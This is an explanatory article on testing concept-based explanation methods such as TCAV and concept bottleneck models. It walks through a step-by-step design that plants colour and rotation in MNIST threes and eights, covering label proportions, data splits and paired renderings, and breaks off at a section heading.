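# Testing concept explanations with rotation and colour planted in MNIST, EMNIST and CelebA

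## Concept explanations and the reason for planting known concepts

A concept explanation explains an image classifier's predictions in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "red" or "rotated", instead of individual pixels. To test whether a method produces correct explanations, some researchers add known concepts to images, called planted concepts. They colour or rotate handwritten digits by a fixed procedure, decide how often each colour goes with each digit, train a classifier on the result, and check what the method reports. The labels for planted concepts are exact because the researchers' own code added the concepts.

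An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores, one per class. A digit classifier returns ten scores and predicts the digit with the highest. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. If a layer has 512 units, its activations for one image are 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training adjusts the network until its scores are right on labelled images, but it does not assign a meaning to any of the 512 numbers.

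"This classifier relies on red when it predicts 3" is a claim about the network's inner computation. It can be false even if every 3 in the data is red, since the network may have learned the shape and ignored the colour. Heat maps, an older kind of explanation that marks the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, don't help much here because they would highlight the stroke of a red 3 in either case. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of papers up to July 2023, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) say that a main reason for the move to concepts is that heat maps show where a network responds but not what it responds to. They separate post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training, from models with concepts built in.

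### Three families of methods

The best-known post-hoc method, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), lets an analyst define a concept by collecting images that show it and images that do not. This collection, called a probe set, is separate from the network's training images. For "red", the analyst runs red digits and other digits through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points to the red side.

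The next step asks what happens to a class score when the activations move a little way along the CAV. For concept $C$, class $k$, layer $l$ and image $x$, the directional sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation vector of the image, $v_C^l$ is the CAV scaled to length one, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the score for class $k$. A positive value means that a small push towards "red" raises the score for, say, 3. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which this happens:

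$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0 \,\right]$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the images of class $k$, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an image with positive sensitivity and 0 for any other. If the sensitivity to "red" is positive for 870 out of 1,000 images of a 3, the score is 0.87. The score counts signs only, so a push that barely moves the output counts as much as one that flips the prediction. A classifier with a faint but uniform liking for red 3s would get a perfect 1.0. A score near 0 does not mean that the concept is irrelevant either; it means that the concept counts against the class.

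Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of an object-recognition network.

A deeper difficulty is that the concept may not lie along one direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that sorts tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer has to separate the four classes with flat boundaries, but training does not require a single flat boundary between the striped animals and the plain ones. Tigers and zebras can sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, so that no such boundary exists. They replace the direction with a region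 of activation space, which may have a curved boundary or several parts, and count how many of a class's images fall inside it.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) puts the concepts inside the model instead. The first part of the model, $g$, takes the image and predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list. The second part, $f$, predicts the class from those values alone, so the whole prediction is $f(g(x))$. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a set-up in which $f$ is linear and a unit for "red" helps to decide between an apple and a pear. A digit version might give "red: 0.97, rotated: 0.04, closed loop: 0.02" and predict a 3 from these and a few more shape concepts. A user can then set "red" to zero and see whether the model still predicts a 3. This edit changes a number inside the model. As Koh and colleagues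 stress, it does not show how repainting the real object would affect its true label.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and in the sequential version, it learns from the values that $g$ predicts. In the joint version, both parts learn at once, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the test images, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%.

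Joint training does better because it lets the concept values shift towards whatever helps the class prediction, but those values can then carry information about more than the concept. A digit model could learn to output 0.97 for "red" on a red 3 and 0.93 on a red 8, so that the colour unit also encodes shape. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the second part of the model comes to rely on this leaked information instead of the concepts, which undermines both the interpretation of the concept values and users' edits to them. The paper also lists the cost of labelling concepts in every training image as a drawback, though some later variants do not need these labels.

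CAVs and standard bottleneck models both require somebody to name the concept first, whereas in unsupervised concept discovery people name it last. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, ACE. It took about 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 pieces). It resized every piece to the network's input size, ran it through the network, and grouped pieces with similar activations. It then dropped the outliers and gave each group a TCAV score. People looked at the resulting groups and named them. In a test with 30 participants, 56% on average described a group with its most frequent word or a synonym. On a class of red 3s, such a method might return a group of curved red fragments, and somebody would have to decide whether the group means "red", "curved" or both. Rotation seems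 even harder to find this way, because it is a property of the whole digit and the method begins by cutting digits up.

### What photographs leave open

When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. The explanation is plausible, but photographs with a jersey usually also contain a player and a court, so it is hard to tell from them which of these the network uses. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted jersey fragments onto blank backgrounds, and the network still classified the resulting images as basketball. This is decent evidence that jerseys can be enough, but weaker evidence about how the network classifies ordinary photographs, because they look very different from the pasted images.

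Asking people to label the concepts creates other problems. The attribute labels in the bird data were so noisy that Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote: if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow in the training data was given that label. After that step, the concept labels add no information beyond the species name. A model that recognises the crow and infers black wings from the species would therefore score as well on concept accuracy as a model that detects black wings. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, more generally, a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned spurious correlations.

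Concepts are also correlated in the world. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) found a high correlation between the labels "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" in face photographs. A vector fitted to one will partly be a vector for the other. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ordinary networks also entangle concepts so thoroughly that tracing the influence of any single one on the prediction becomes intractable.

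Kim and colleagues gave an early answer to this. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, replacing the correct caption with a random word at a chosen probability $p$. They trained four networks at different values of $p$ and tested each on images without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have used the picture, while one whose accuracy collapsed must have used the caption. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture at every noise level, even where the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, the more important concept varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. Fifty people who saw heat maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues fairly called their measure an "approximated ground truth", since a drop in accuracy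 without captions shows that the caption mattered but not how much it moved any one score. Still, they could compare TCAV with heat maps only because they had added the captions themselves.

### Scoring an explanation by what it reproduces

The main alternative to planting leaves the images alone. A complete explanation should contain enough to get the model's output back, so one can try to rebuild the output from the explanation and measure the error. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, make this precise for discovery methods. An explanation there consists of a strength $p_{i,k}(x)$ for each concept $k$ in image $x$, and an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for each concept in class $i$. The rule that turns these back into class scores is the surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja use a plain weighted sum:

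$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(x)$$

They keep the surrogate simple because it stands for the arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that takes another neural network, the reader is no better off than before. They call the measure SURF and compute two errors. One is the average absolute gap between the real and rebuilt class scores. The other is half the summed gap between the class probabilities, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

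They also object to the more common practice of deleting a concept and measuring how far accuracy falls. They argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, and that an image with a grey patch may differ so much from the training data that the network's response means little. Planted concepts avoid much of this problem. A researcher can change a red digit to green, and the result is a normal image as long as the training set had green digits of that class.

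Faithfulness has no ground truth, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, so they tested SURF on three explanations whose order from best to worst they already knew. The first used the network's own last-layer weights, so it was correct by construction. The second kept the directions but used random importances, and the third was entirely random. SURF's probability error was 0 for the first, 0.862 for the second and 0.883 for the third. A measure from an earlier method, ICE, gave both the first and second perfect scores because it ignores importances. One version of the measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, did worse. Its surrogate agreed with the network's top class on 9% of images for the correct explanation and 97.6% for the entirely random one.

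Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, and judged none of them faithful. On object photographs, explanations from ICE led to the same top class as the network 98.9% of the time, yet had a probability error of 0.628. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, had the lowest error, 0.195. On the CelebA faces, attribute accuracy ranged from 19.6% to 96.6% across the methods. These results cover only the last layer, where the network itself computes exactly a weighted sum. SURF does not apply to earlier layers.

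The approach can be applied widely because it needs no concept labels and works on a network already trained on photographs. However, it cannot check whether a concept has been given the right name. The explanation with the perfect score in the test above is a table of weights that no person can read, and Kumar and Ahuja say they make no judgement about interpretability. If every 3 in the test images is red, the direction that a person has labelled "red" may nearly coincide with the direction for the shape of a 3, and the surrogate then gets the same score under either label.

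To measure the effect of a planted concept such as colour, a researcher draws the same 3 in red and in green, changing nothing else, and records how much the classifier's output changes. This change, called the reference effect, can be compared with the explanation's claim about "red". Such comparisons cover only the planted concepts and leave the rest of the classifier's computation unexamined. A method that succeeds on coloured digits may still fail on make-up in images of faces, but if it fails on the digits, there is little reason to trust it on the faces.

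### The three image collections

A concept is easiest to plant in images that lack it, which is much of the appeal of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges list 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all centred and scaled to a standard size. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible levels of grey, and its only label is the digit, from 0 to 9. Because the images are greyscale, researchers must have added any colour in a classifier's input. The images are slightly less free of rotation, because handwriting already slants. Classifying the digits is nearly trivial for modern networks. By 2017 several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy, a level at which the labels come into doubt.

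EMNIST extends the collection to letters. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, converted 128-by-128 black-and-white scans from the larger handwriting archive behind MNIST to MNIST's format, so that code written for one dataset runs on the other. The full set has 814,255 characters in 62 classes (ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 small letters), and it also comes in five other arrangements. One of these, the Letters set, puts the capital and small forms of each letter in one class, so "A" and "a" share a label despite their different shapes. NIST, the US standards institute that holds the archive, lists the Letters set as 145,600 images in 26 balanced classes. A table in the paper lists 103,600 images in 37 classes, which conflicts with the paper's own description of 26 classes, so NIST's figures are the ones to use.

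Unlike the digits, CelebA consists of celebrity photographs from the internet that already contain concepts. The *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page from MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that built the dataset, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Eyeglasses", "Smiling" and "Blond Hair", and the positions of five facial landmarks. The University of Central Florida's *CelebA* page describes colour images of 178 by 218 pixels. A commercial labelling company supplied the attributes, whose quality varies. A researcher can use the attributes as they stand, choose images so that two attributes coincide at a set rate, or plant a new concept in the images, but in each case the faces still contain correlations that the digits lack.

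## Building a digit dataset with planted rotation and colour, step by step

Threes and eights suit a first dataset because their shapes are similar enough that colour could plausibly help a classifier, and because a quarter turn doesn't make either digit into the other. The design below trains a classifier on 5,000 of each from MNIST's training set. It colours 90% of the threes and 10% of the eights red, and the rest green. It also rotates half of each class by 90 degrees, regardless of colour. Colour therefore predicts the class fairly well, but rotation does not predict it.

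1. Choose the source images. MNIST's training file has 6,131 threes and 5,851 eights, and its test file has 1,010 and 974. Shuffle each class before picking, because the files are not in random order. LeCun and colleagues note, for example, that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner than the last 5,000.
2. Split them. From each class in the training file, take 5,000 images to train the classifier, 240 for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 600 for the probe set. From the test file, take 900 of each class for testing.
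3. Draw the concept labels. For the training threes, write a list with 2,250 entries of "red, upright", 2,250 of "red, rotated", 250 of "green, upright" and 250 of "green, rotated". Shuffle the list and hand out the entries one by one. Swap the colours for the eights. Use the same proportions for validation, but put equal numbers of each class, colour and orientation in the probe set. Give every test image all four combinations of colour and orientation.
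4. Render the images. A pixel with grey value $g$ becomes $(g, 0, 0)$ for red or $(0, g, 0)$ for green, so the background stays black and the strokes keep their soft edges. A 90-degree rotation only moves pixels around the 28-by-28 grid, whereas most other angles also blur them.
5. Store the labels. Write one row per rendered image with the number of its source image, the digit, the colour, the orientation, the split and the random seed.

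The shuffled list in step 3 gives exact counts. Tossing weighted coins for each image would give the right proportions only on average, and the number of green, rotated threes would typically miss 250 by about 15. In step 4, the network must receive all three colour channels, because the usual conversion to greyscale gives green about twice the weight of red and would turn a difference in colour into one in brightness.

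### Label proportions

The training set then has eight cells:

| Digit | Red, upright | Red, rotated | Green, upright | Green, rotated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 250 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 8 | 250 | 250 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 5,000 |

Three numbers summarise how closely colour follows class. To get the correlation, let $Y$ be 1 for a three and 0 for an eight, and let $C$ be 1 for red and 0 for green. Half the images are threes, half are red, and 45% are both, so

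$$\phi = \frac{P(Y{=}1, C{=}1) - P(Y{=}1)\,P(C{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)\,P(C{=}1)\,P(C{=}0)}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.25}{0.25} = 0.8$$

The mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the digit disappears once the colour is visible. Beforehand the digit is a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards it is a 90-to-10 bet, with 0.469 bits:

$$I(Y;C) = 1 - \left(-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1\right) = 1 - 0.469 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

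A classifier that ignores shape and predicts "three" for red digits and "eight" for green ones is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 images, or 90%.

More generally, with classes of equal size, if a share $p$ of the threes and $1-p$ of the eights are red, the correlation is $2p - 1$.

| Red threes / red eights | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Colour-only accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
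| 70% / 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.8 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

These scales are easy to confuse when comparing experiments. If 80% of the images in a dataset have the expected colour, the correlation is 0.6, and knowing the colour removes only slightly more than a quarter of the uncertainty. Rotation is in the top row of the table. It is also uncorrelated with colour, since 2,500 of the 5,000 red images are rotated and so are 2,500 of the green ones.

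### Keeping the splits apart

A network can fit its training images almost perfectly, including odd ones that it would get wrong if they were new. Its activations may separate threes from eights, or red from green, more cleanly on those images than on new ones, and a CAV fitted to them would then look better than it is. The probe set and the test set therefore need their own source images. LeCun and colleagues used different writers for MNIST's training and test files, but the probe digits come from the training file and may share writers with the classifier's digits. This hardly matters for colour but could matter a little for rotation, because people slant their digits differently.

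All renderings of one source image must stay in the same split. If the red version of a three with an odd stroke is in the training set and the green version is in the test set, a network that has memorised the stroke will classify the green version correctly. The test accuracy will then overstate how well the network classifies new threes. It will also understate the role of colour, because the network can recognise the stroke without the red.

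A test set with the training proportions hides reliance on colour. The colour-only classifier scores 90% on it, as a mediocre digit classifier might, but 50% on a balanced set and 10% if the colours are swapped. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports an experiment in which every digit had its own colour during training and the test set shuffled or inverted the colours. A simple network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. Milder reliance is harder to see. A network that gets every red three and green eight right, but only 80% of the green threes and red eights, scores 98% at the training proportions and 90% on a balanced set. Measuring accuracy separately for each of the eight cells reveals the lower accuracy on green threes and red eights.

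The validation images are an exception and should keep the training proportions. Using balanced images to decide when to stop training would favour networks that rely less on colour, so the planted correlation would no longer be the only influence on what the network learns.

A direction that separates red from green on upright digits might encode "red and upright" instead of "red". To check, one can fit the CAV on only the upright probe digits and test whether it still separates the colours on the rotated ones. One can also hold out a combination from the classifier's training, for instance all 250 red, rotated eights, and test the network on them later. This tests whether the network has learned colour and rotation separately or has learned each combination by itself. But it also lowers the share of red eights in their class from 10% to 5.3% and the share of rotated eights from 50% to 47.4%,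 so rotation now carries a little information about the digit. Holding out combinations in the probe set is the better default because it doesn't change these proportions.

### Images for the probe set

The choice of probe set can change an explanation even when the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one scene classifier twice, once with concept-labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with those from Pascal. A method that assigns concepts to single units of the network gave 60 of 123 units very different labels in the two cases. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

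They also fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors did well on their own collections, with average scores of 92.0 and 88.1, where guessing gives 50. Yet the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087), where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For comparison, two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine about 0.04 from zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

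With planted concepts it is possible to work out by hand how a bad probe set misleads. One simple way to fit a CAV is to subtract the average activation of the green images from that of the red images. Imagine a layer with two units. The first is $+1$ for a three and $-1$ for an eight, and the second is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for green. An analyst who collects red and green images with the training proportions gets 90% threes among the red ones and 90% eights among the green ones. The averages are $(0.8, 1)$ and $(-0.8, -1)$, and the CAV is

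$$v_{\text{red}} = (0.8,\ 1) - (-0.8,\ -1) = (1.6,\ 2)$$

Now suppose the rest of the network uses only the first unit and so ignores colour. The gradient of the score for "three" is $(1, 0)$, and the sensitivity to "red" is $(1,0) \cdot (1.6, 2) = 1.6$ for every image. (Scaling the CAV to length one would not change the sign.) The TCAV score is therefore 1.0, the maximum, for a concept the network does not use. Refitting the CAV on other samples would not help, because each sample would have the same imbalance. If both colour sets contain equal numbers of threes and eights, the averages are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, the CAV is $(0, 2)$, and the sensitivity is correctly zero.

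Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, require this balance in every concept set, with the same number of images from each class, and use 100 to 300 images per concept. In the design above, each colour set has 300 threes and 300 eights, with half of each rotated, so the CAV for "red" cannot encode orientation either.

Another way to keep the digit out of the colour vector is to use probe images without digits. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes shuffling each digit's pixels until the shape is gone, then colouring the foreground pixels. In their caption experiment, Kim and colleagues similarly fitted the caption vector to images with a readable caption and scrambled pixels everywhere else. *Concept Distillation* (2023) uses flat patches of colour as positive examples and white blobs of random shape on black as negative ones. These patches and blobs may differ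 in more than colour, however. If the patches fill the frame, the vector could partly encode how much of the image is lit. Shuffled digits avoid that problem, but they don't look much like handwriting. Neither approach works for rotation, because flat patches and scrambled digits have no orientation.

For shape concepts, a recent alternative is to draw the probe images from scratch. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, did this for six concepts in MNIST: lines, curves, circles, semicircles, right angles and crossings. Their program draws each shape on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels and shrinks it to MNIST's 28 by 28 with smoothed edges. It varies the shape (lines are 8 to 18 pixels long, for instance), turns it in steps of 20 degrees from 0 to 160, and moves it by up to 5 pixels in each direction. This gave 1,500 images per concept, divided into fixed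 sets of 72.25% for training, 12.25% for validation and 15% for testing. (These add up to 99.5%, so the middle figure is probably a slip for 12.75%.)

A drawn line belongs to no digit class, so the imbalance in the example above cannot arise. Lines also appear at many angles, which makes a vector for "line" unlikely to encode one orientation. However, a clean semicircle in an empty frame differs from one inside a handwritten three. Dankworth and colleagues partly mixed the drawings with ordinary task images to reduce this gap, but anyone who does this has to check the class balance again.

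They combined concepts even more freely for traffic signs, where each of 7,227 probe images combines a shape, a colour and a symbol on a random background. Some show blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. On real roads, the octagon and the word "STOP" occur on the same sign, so no set of realistic photographs could separate the two concepts.

Such images seem to conflict with the advice from Ramaswamy and colleagues to choose probe images distributed like the training data. Taken literally, that advice would make 90% of the red images threes again. The two recommendations are compatible if "distributed like" refers to how the images look and not to which concepts occur together. This is easy with planted digits because the handwriting, the shade of red and the rendering code stay the same, and only the proportions change. With photographs, there is usually a trade-off between matching the look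 of the training images and changing which concepts occur together.

### Planted concepts and the reference effect

The correlation of 0.8 is a property of the images, and a network trained on them may or may not use colour. If the network classifies every image correctly by shape, colour can't improve its predictions, because it adds no information about the class once the shape is clear. But colour is much easier to compute than shape, so a network may learn to use it early in training and keep using it. Whether the network uses colour can even differ between two training runs on the same images.

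In several cases, networks have not used a planted cue or have used it less than expected, as with the cab captions of Kim and colleagues. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. They connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, where many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

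One remedy is to weaken the competing cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) warns that a model could ignore a new feature even if it correlates perfectly with the label, and proposes reassigning labels before adding the feature. For the digits, this would mean giving each image a random label, "A" or "B", and then colouring 90% of the As and 10% of the Bs red. Shape no longer predicts the label, so any accuracy above 50% on new images must come from colour. This shows whether the network uses colour, but it replaces digit recognition with a rather artificial task.

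Zhang and colleagues set network weights by hand instead of training them. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It detects exact colour values and counts the pixels of each colour, so the features it uses are known. However, it does not represent trained networks well, and they treat it as a sanity check that can expose a faulty explanation method but cannot confirm that a method is good.

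The more general solution is to leave the training alone and measure what the network does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that researchers call ground truth. One is the set of features that determine the label in the data. The other is the set of features that influence the model's output, including any spurious ones. An explanation of a model should match the second, and they define the true importance of a component as the change in output when it is removed:

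$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the image, and $x \setminus S_j$ is that image without component $S_j$. The test builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the network. A network trained on black-and-white silhouettes of the birds reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.89. Its mistakes do not invalidate the test, because $g_j$ describes how the model actually behaves, including when it is wrong.

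Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested methods that assign importance to pixels and other input features, not concept methods. On the silhouettes, none of the six methods came close to the measured importances, and the best scored 0.38 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The same distinction applies to planted colour, except that repainting replaces removal.

For the digits, the two images in the comparison are paired renderings, meaning versions of one source image that differ only in colour. If $x_i^{c,r}$ is source image $i$ with colour $c$ and orientation $r$, and $h_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, the reference effect of red on class $k$ is

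$$\Delta_k(i, r) = h_k\!\left(x_i^{\text{red},\,r}\right) - h_k\!\left(x_i^{\text{green},\,r}\right)$$

The average over all test threes, in both orientations, gives a value for the whole class. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) develops this kind of average into a measure and reports that simpler baselines tend to overestimate the importance of colour. It helps to keep the two orientations separate at first, because a single number for red can't describe the network well if red adds a lot to upright threes and little to rotated ones.

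The apparent size of a colour effect depends on the units. Suppose the network gives a clearly written three a 99.8% probability of being a three in red and 99.0% in green, a difference of less than one percentage point. For a messy three, the probabilities are 60% and 23%, a difference of 37 points. On the log-odds scale, where probability $P$ becomes $\ln(P/(1-P))$, both differences are about 1.6. Repainting had the same effect on the network's evidence in both cases, but the probability changed less for the clear digit because it was already close to 100%. With two classes, the log-odds are the score for "three" minus the score for "eight". TCAV takes gradients of the raw class scores, so a reference in probabilities would penalise it for a difference in units. It is also best to compute the gradient and the reference from the same quantity, because a change that raises both class scores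 equally increases the score for "three" without affecting the prediction.

Paired renderings are another reason to choose 90% over 100% in this design. The training set contains 500 green threes, which play the same role as the birds without beaks, so a three repainted green is still a normal image for the network.

The explanation method should not have access to the pairs. It could use them to fit an almost ideal colour vector by averaging the differences between the red and green activations of the same digits. Nobody can do this with ordinary photographs, so success would be weak evidence of how well the method works in practice. Each probe image therefore appears in only one version, and the pairs stay in the test set.

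### Scoring what a method recovers

The easiest check is the sign of the effect. The TCAV score should be above 0.5 if repainting threes from green to red raises their average score for "three", and below 0.5 if repainting lowers it. Guessing is right half the time, and a design with two classes and two concepts yields only four signs per network, so a perfect result on one network is weak evidence. Methods that produce a value per image can be checked image by image, which gives more data.

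Ranking images by effect is more demanding. Pfau and colleagues take all pairs of test images and count how often the method puts the image with the larger measured effect first, so guessing gives 50%. Their two datasets are clothing images with planted textures, such as spirals and zigzags, and microscope images of lymph nodes in which they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue. For both, they measured the effect by running the network on two versions of the same image.

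Their own method, RCAV, moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records the change in class probability, whereas TCAV uses only the gradient at the starting point. RCAV ordered 64% of the pairs correctly for texture and 92% for contrast, against 53% and 45% for TCAV. The contrast comparison favours RCAV because it comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the three other layers they report, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly and RCAV 83% to 91%. TCAV was also designed to describe whole classes, not single images. RCAV still looks clearly better on contrast, but by a smaller margin than 92% against 45%.

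A method can rank images well and still be wrong about how large the effect is. TCAV counts only signs, so its score can't be compared with a reference effect of 1.6. RCAV predicts a change, but the size of that change depends on the distance moved along the CAV. When Pfau and colleagues increased that distance from 0.1 to 100, the average predicted change grew about 1,500-fold, from 0.00002 to 0.03, while the share of correctly ordered pairs stayed between 81% and 94%. To compare sizes fairly, one would have to fix the distance in advance, for instance at the typical gap between red and green probe images along the CAV. The average absolute difference from the reference effect would then be a sensible error measure.

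If a method fails, the paired renderings can help explain why. For each test image, one can subtract the green version's activations from the red version's. A single vector can represent colour in that layer if these differences all point roughly the same way, but even a well-fitted CAV will fail if they scatter. Pfau and colleagues found that one direction captured 37% to 84% of the differences for contrast, depending on the layer, but only 24% to 44% for texture, which fits the lower ranking scores for texture.

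Testing for false alarms requires a concept that the network does not use. Rotation may not qualify, even though it has no correlation with class in this design, because a network may well be less certain about rotated threes than upright ones. A cleaner control is a second network, trained on the same digits with red on 50% of each class. If comparing paired renderings shows that repainting a digit barely changes this network's output, every explanation that lists colour as important is a false alarm.

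Pfau and colleagues did not have such a control for photographs, so they chose concepts that seemed irrelevant: colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. TCAV gave a significant effect in every layer they tested. RCAV gave one in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture, and in none after correction for multiple tests. Nobody measured whether colour affects how the network classifies aprons, so some of these effects may have been real.

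Much of the difference came from the statistical test. Pfau and colleagues found that TCAV's t-test underestimates how much scores vary when the concept is meaningless. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the probe images' "concept" and "not concept" labels, refits the vector, and repeats this 500 times. The real vector counts as significant only if few of the shuffled ones have an equally extreme score. In the shark example, before the correction for multiple tests, this change cut TCAV's false alarms from 100% to 60% and RCAV's from 93% to 13%.

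TCAV scores are also least stable for unused concepts. In the two-unit example, balanced probe images gave a sensitivity of exactly zero. With a finite sample, it would be slightly above or below zero, and since the gradient is the same for every image, the TCAV score would jump between 1 and 0. Using more probe images would shrink the error but not stop the jumps. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images. But the variance of the TCAV score often levels off because sensitivities near zero keep changing sign, so an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the comparison images among several runs and averaging the scores.

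Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with splitting the images. They would use all of them to fit one CAV and replace each image's yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the sensitivity of image $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across CAVs refitted on new samples. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply the vote rises. A sensitivity near zero now counts as about half a vote.

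For a single image and an unused concept, the yes-or-no vote is a fair coin toss with variance 0.25, whatever the sample size. Averaging five runs reduces this to 0.05. The graded vote has a variance of 0.083 with $\kappa = 1$ and 0.032 with $\kappa = 0.5$, which gives the same average as five separate runs. Under their assumptions, one CAV with $\kappa = 0.5$ therefore does better than five with yes-or-no votes. Those assumptions include normally distributed noise and a good estimate of $\tau_i$, which may be hard to get from a few hundred images. Wenkmann and Garreau compared only versions with yes-or-no votes, and for those their advice to average is still sound. Neither approach corrects the error from an unbalanced probe set, which is the same in every run.

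Schnoor and colleagues also distinguish whether a layer encodes a concept, which is measured by the accuracy of the linear classifier behind a CAV, from whether the network uses it, which is measured by the sensitivities. The two are easy to confuse when the concept is colour. Red and green digits differ in their input channels, so almost any layer will separate them, and an accuracy near 100% does not show that the network uses colour.

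Repeats have to cover both training the network and fitting the CAV. Ten random seeds for training and 50 CAVs per network give 500 scores but only ten networks. Each network needs its own reference effect because one may rely on colour more than another. A t-test on all 500 scores would treat them as independent and make the result look far more certain than it is. It is better to average the 50 scores for each network, compare that average with the network's reference effect, and report how the ten comparisons vary.

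## Rotation planted in digits and letters, alone and with colour

Colouring a digit leaves its shape intact, but rotating it can blur the strokes, push corners out of the frame or turn it into a different digit. A CAV fitted to rotated images may then encode one of these side effects instead of orientation. Quarter turns of threes and eights avoid all of these side effects, but other angles and characters need more care.

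### Blur and clipped corners

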